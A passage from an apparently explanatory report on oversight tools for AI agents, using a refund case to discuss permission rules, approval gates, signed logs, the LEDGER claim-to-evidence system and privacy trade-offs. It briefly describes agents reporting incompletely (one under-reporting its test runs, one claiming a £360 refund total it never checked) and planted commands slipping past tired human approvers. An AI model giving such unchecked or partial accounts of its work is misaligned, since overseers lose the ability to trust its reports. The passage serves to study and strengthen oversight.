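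Participants chose "ask" for most of the rules (114 of 140), so they still had to decide on those actions during the day, and they usually approved them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The experiment doesn't explain why people with their own rules approved so often. It may partly be because cautious people chose "never" and so saw no prompts, leaving more permissive people in the figures, but this can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 people saw a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% and 39% in the other groups. One guess is that people were less suspicious of a prompt because their own rule had produced it.

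The simulated day put nobody's money or data at risk. The researcher also recruited some participants later and assigned them all to write rules. This weakens the random assignment, although the result was similar for the earlier participants alone.

In a company, the process owner would write most of the rules. Her £200 limit lets smaller refunds go ahead automatically, but above the limit it is an "ask" rule, which depends on how carefully the team lead checks each request. A rule that didn't rely on the team lead might forbid any refund to a customer for an hour after the harness has blocked a larger one. The experiment supports narrower rules only indirectly. Its four categories were broad, so a single answer for "spending money" had to cover both a taxi the user needed and a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

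### Linking each claim to its evidence

The first three practices control what an agent does. LEDGER, a system from August 2026, helps people check the agent's account afterwards. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, start from the way a reviewer works: she reads a claim and wants to know what supports it. LEDGER runs alongside an unmodified agent and arranges the record of its session in three layers:

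- **Trace records** are the original messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary code copies and indexes.
- **Evidence nodes** group related records into one piece of work, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and other products have nodes of their own.
- **Workflow nodes** group the evidence into phases, such as planning, carrying out the work, checking it and making a claim.

Labelled links between the nodes show, for example, that an action produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can follow the links back from the agent's final claim and open the original records.

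Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions in Codex. In one, the agent added a route-finding function to a software library. Its closing message reported one successful test run, but the graph showed two. The agent had tested the main function, then noticed and fixed a problem with missing locations and run a second test. A reviewer could see from the graph, but not from the closing message, which test covered which behaviour.

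The developers chose both examples and reviewed them themselves. They didn't ask other people to use LEDGER, and they give no figures for how accurate its links are or how much time it saves. A model groups the records and chooses which links to draw. Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested trace displays that also gave users access to the full trace, and people still missed errors.

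In the refund case, LEDGER might correctly link the claim "I refunded both duplicate charges, £360 in total" to refunds R-901 and R-902. It would show no link to a check of the total against the billing ledger, because the agent never did that check. The missing link would be a useful clue, but the reviewer would have to notice it unprompted, since Kim and colleagues list better highlighting of unchecked results as future work.

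### Questions the practices could answer about a refund

The following table applies the four practices to the Halden Cycles case. It is analysis, since nobody has tested them on refunds.

| Practice | Requester | Process owner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed behaviour in code | Is anything about my request still uncertain? | Do all refunds follow the steps I require? | Which version of the rules was in force? |
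| A gate with signed records | Why has my request stopped? | How often does the agent reach the limit? | What did the agent attempt, who approved it, and has anyone changed the record? |
| Rules written in advance | What can the agent do without asking? | Which decisions have I settled, and which have I left to the team lead? | Which rule allowed this payment? |
| Links from claims to evidence | What supports the total of £360? | In which phase did the run go wrong? | Which records should I read first? |

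A gate records the attempts and a graph can show them side by side, but none of the practices would explain why the agent split the refund. The reason matters less if the manager decides in advance whether splitting a refund is acceptable.

The other open question, whether Halden Cycles received £540, is easier to settle. Code could query the billing ledger after every timeout and before any retry. With the result, the agent could have determined whether to retry, the requester could have checked whether the refund had gone through, and the auditor could have seen how much the company had paid.

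### Where the practices conflict

The full arguments of a tool call help an auditor, but they also contain personal data. Aegis includes code that replaces items such as card numbers and email addresses with labels, yet its reviewers see the full arguments of any call on hold. By default, Ahn and Kim's system stores only a hash, a length and a short preview of the model's raw output. The hash can confirm that a copy of the full text is genuine, but it can't be used to recover the text if no copy was kept.

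Hashing a value also doesn't always keep it secret. Anyone who has the hash of a refund of up to £1,000 can find the amount by hashing every possible sum and looking for a match, unless the company mixes a secret value into the calculation. Hash chains also make it harder to delete data that a customer has the right to have erased, because removing it from an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering would. The usual solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the data without breaking the chain, but an auditor can no longer read what was deleted.

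More complete records take longer to read. A layer such as LEDGER's makes them easier to search, but it adds a model's interpretation that may need checking. For routine questions, a company could avoid much of this reading and checking by having code extract and show only a few fields, such as blocked calls, retries and approvals.

Fixed steps are predictable but handle unusual cases badly, such as a duplicate charge that the bank posts a day late. Code can control retries, totals and limits, where flexibility has little value, while the model interprets the request and flags possible duplicate charges. *Persona-Execution Separation* describes a stricter version of this division, in which the agent works within a fixed written procedure and each call passes through a gate.

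Each unnecessary approval prompt takes attention away from the necessary ones and makes them less effective. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous request as the prompts accumulated. The Halden Cycles run contained seven tool calls. If a company handled 1,000 such runs a day and a gate wrongly flagged 1.2% of the calls, reviewers would face 84 false alarms daily on top of the refunds that need approval. A company may therefore get more protection from a firm rule that blocks a few legitimate refunds than from one that requires approval for every refund.

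### Keeping people's own knowledge

All four practices improve the record or the controls. None gives an employee practice in issuing refunds, so her own knowledge may still fade.

*Agents That Teach* (2026) describes proposals from aviation and medicine for simulation training and a minimum amount of unaided work. It also describes "teach-back" exercises, which make learners engage with a problem before they accept an AI's code. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving people some tasks that an agent could do, at a small loss of efficiency, so that they remain able to judge the agent's results. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI.

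Tests of these recommendations on people who supervise tool-running agents are hard to find, and so are tests of written procedures that staff keep up to date. Such procedures would at least preserve the reasons for a rule, but they do little for anyone's understanding if only the agent reads them. Oertel and colleagues' experiment showed that programmers find errors more easily in code they wrote alone, so regular practice is a plausible remedy. The experiment didn't test how much practice people need or how long the benefit lasts.

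Manual practice need not take much time. If a team of five handles 500 refunds a month and each person processes one manually, that is 1% of the refunds. A trial could assign some employees to do this while the rest keep using the agent. After six months, everyone would process a refund in a test system and look for a planted error in an agent's log. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (half a standard deviation), the trial would need about 64 people in each group. Few billing departments are that large, so several companies would have to run it together.
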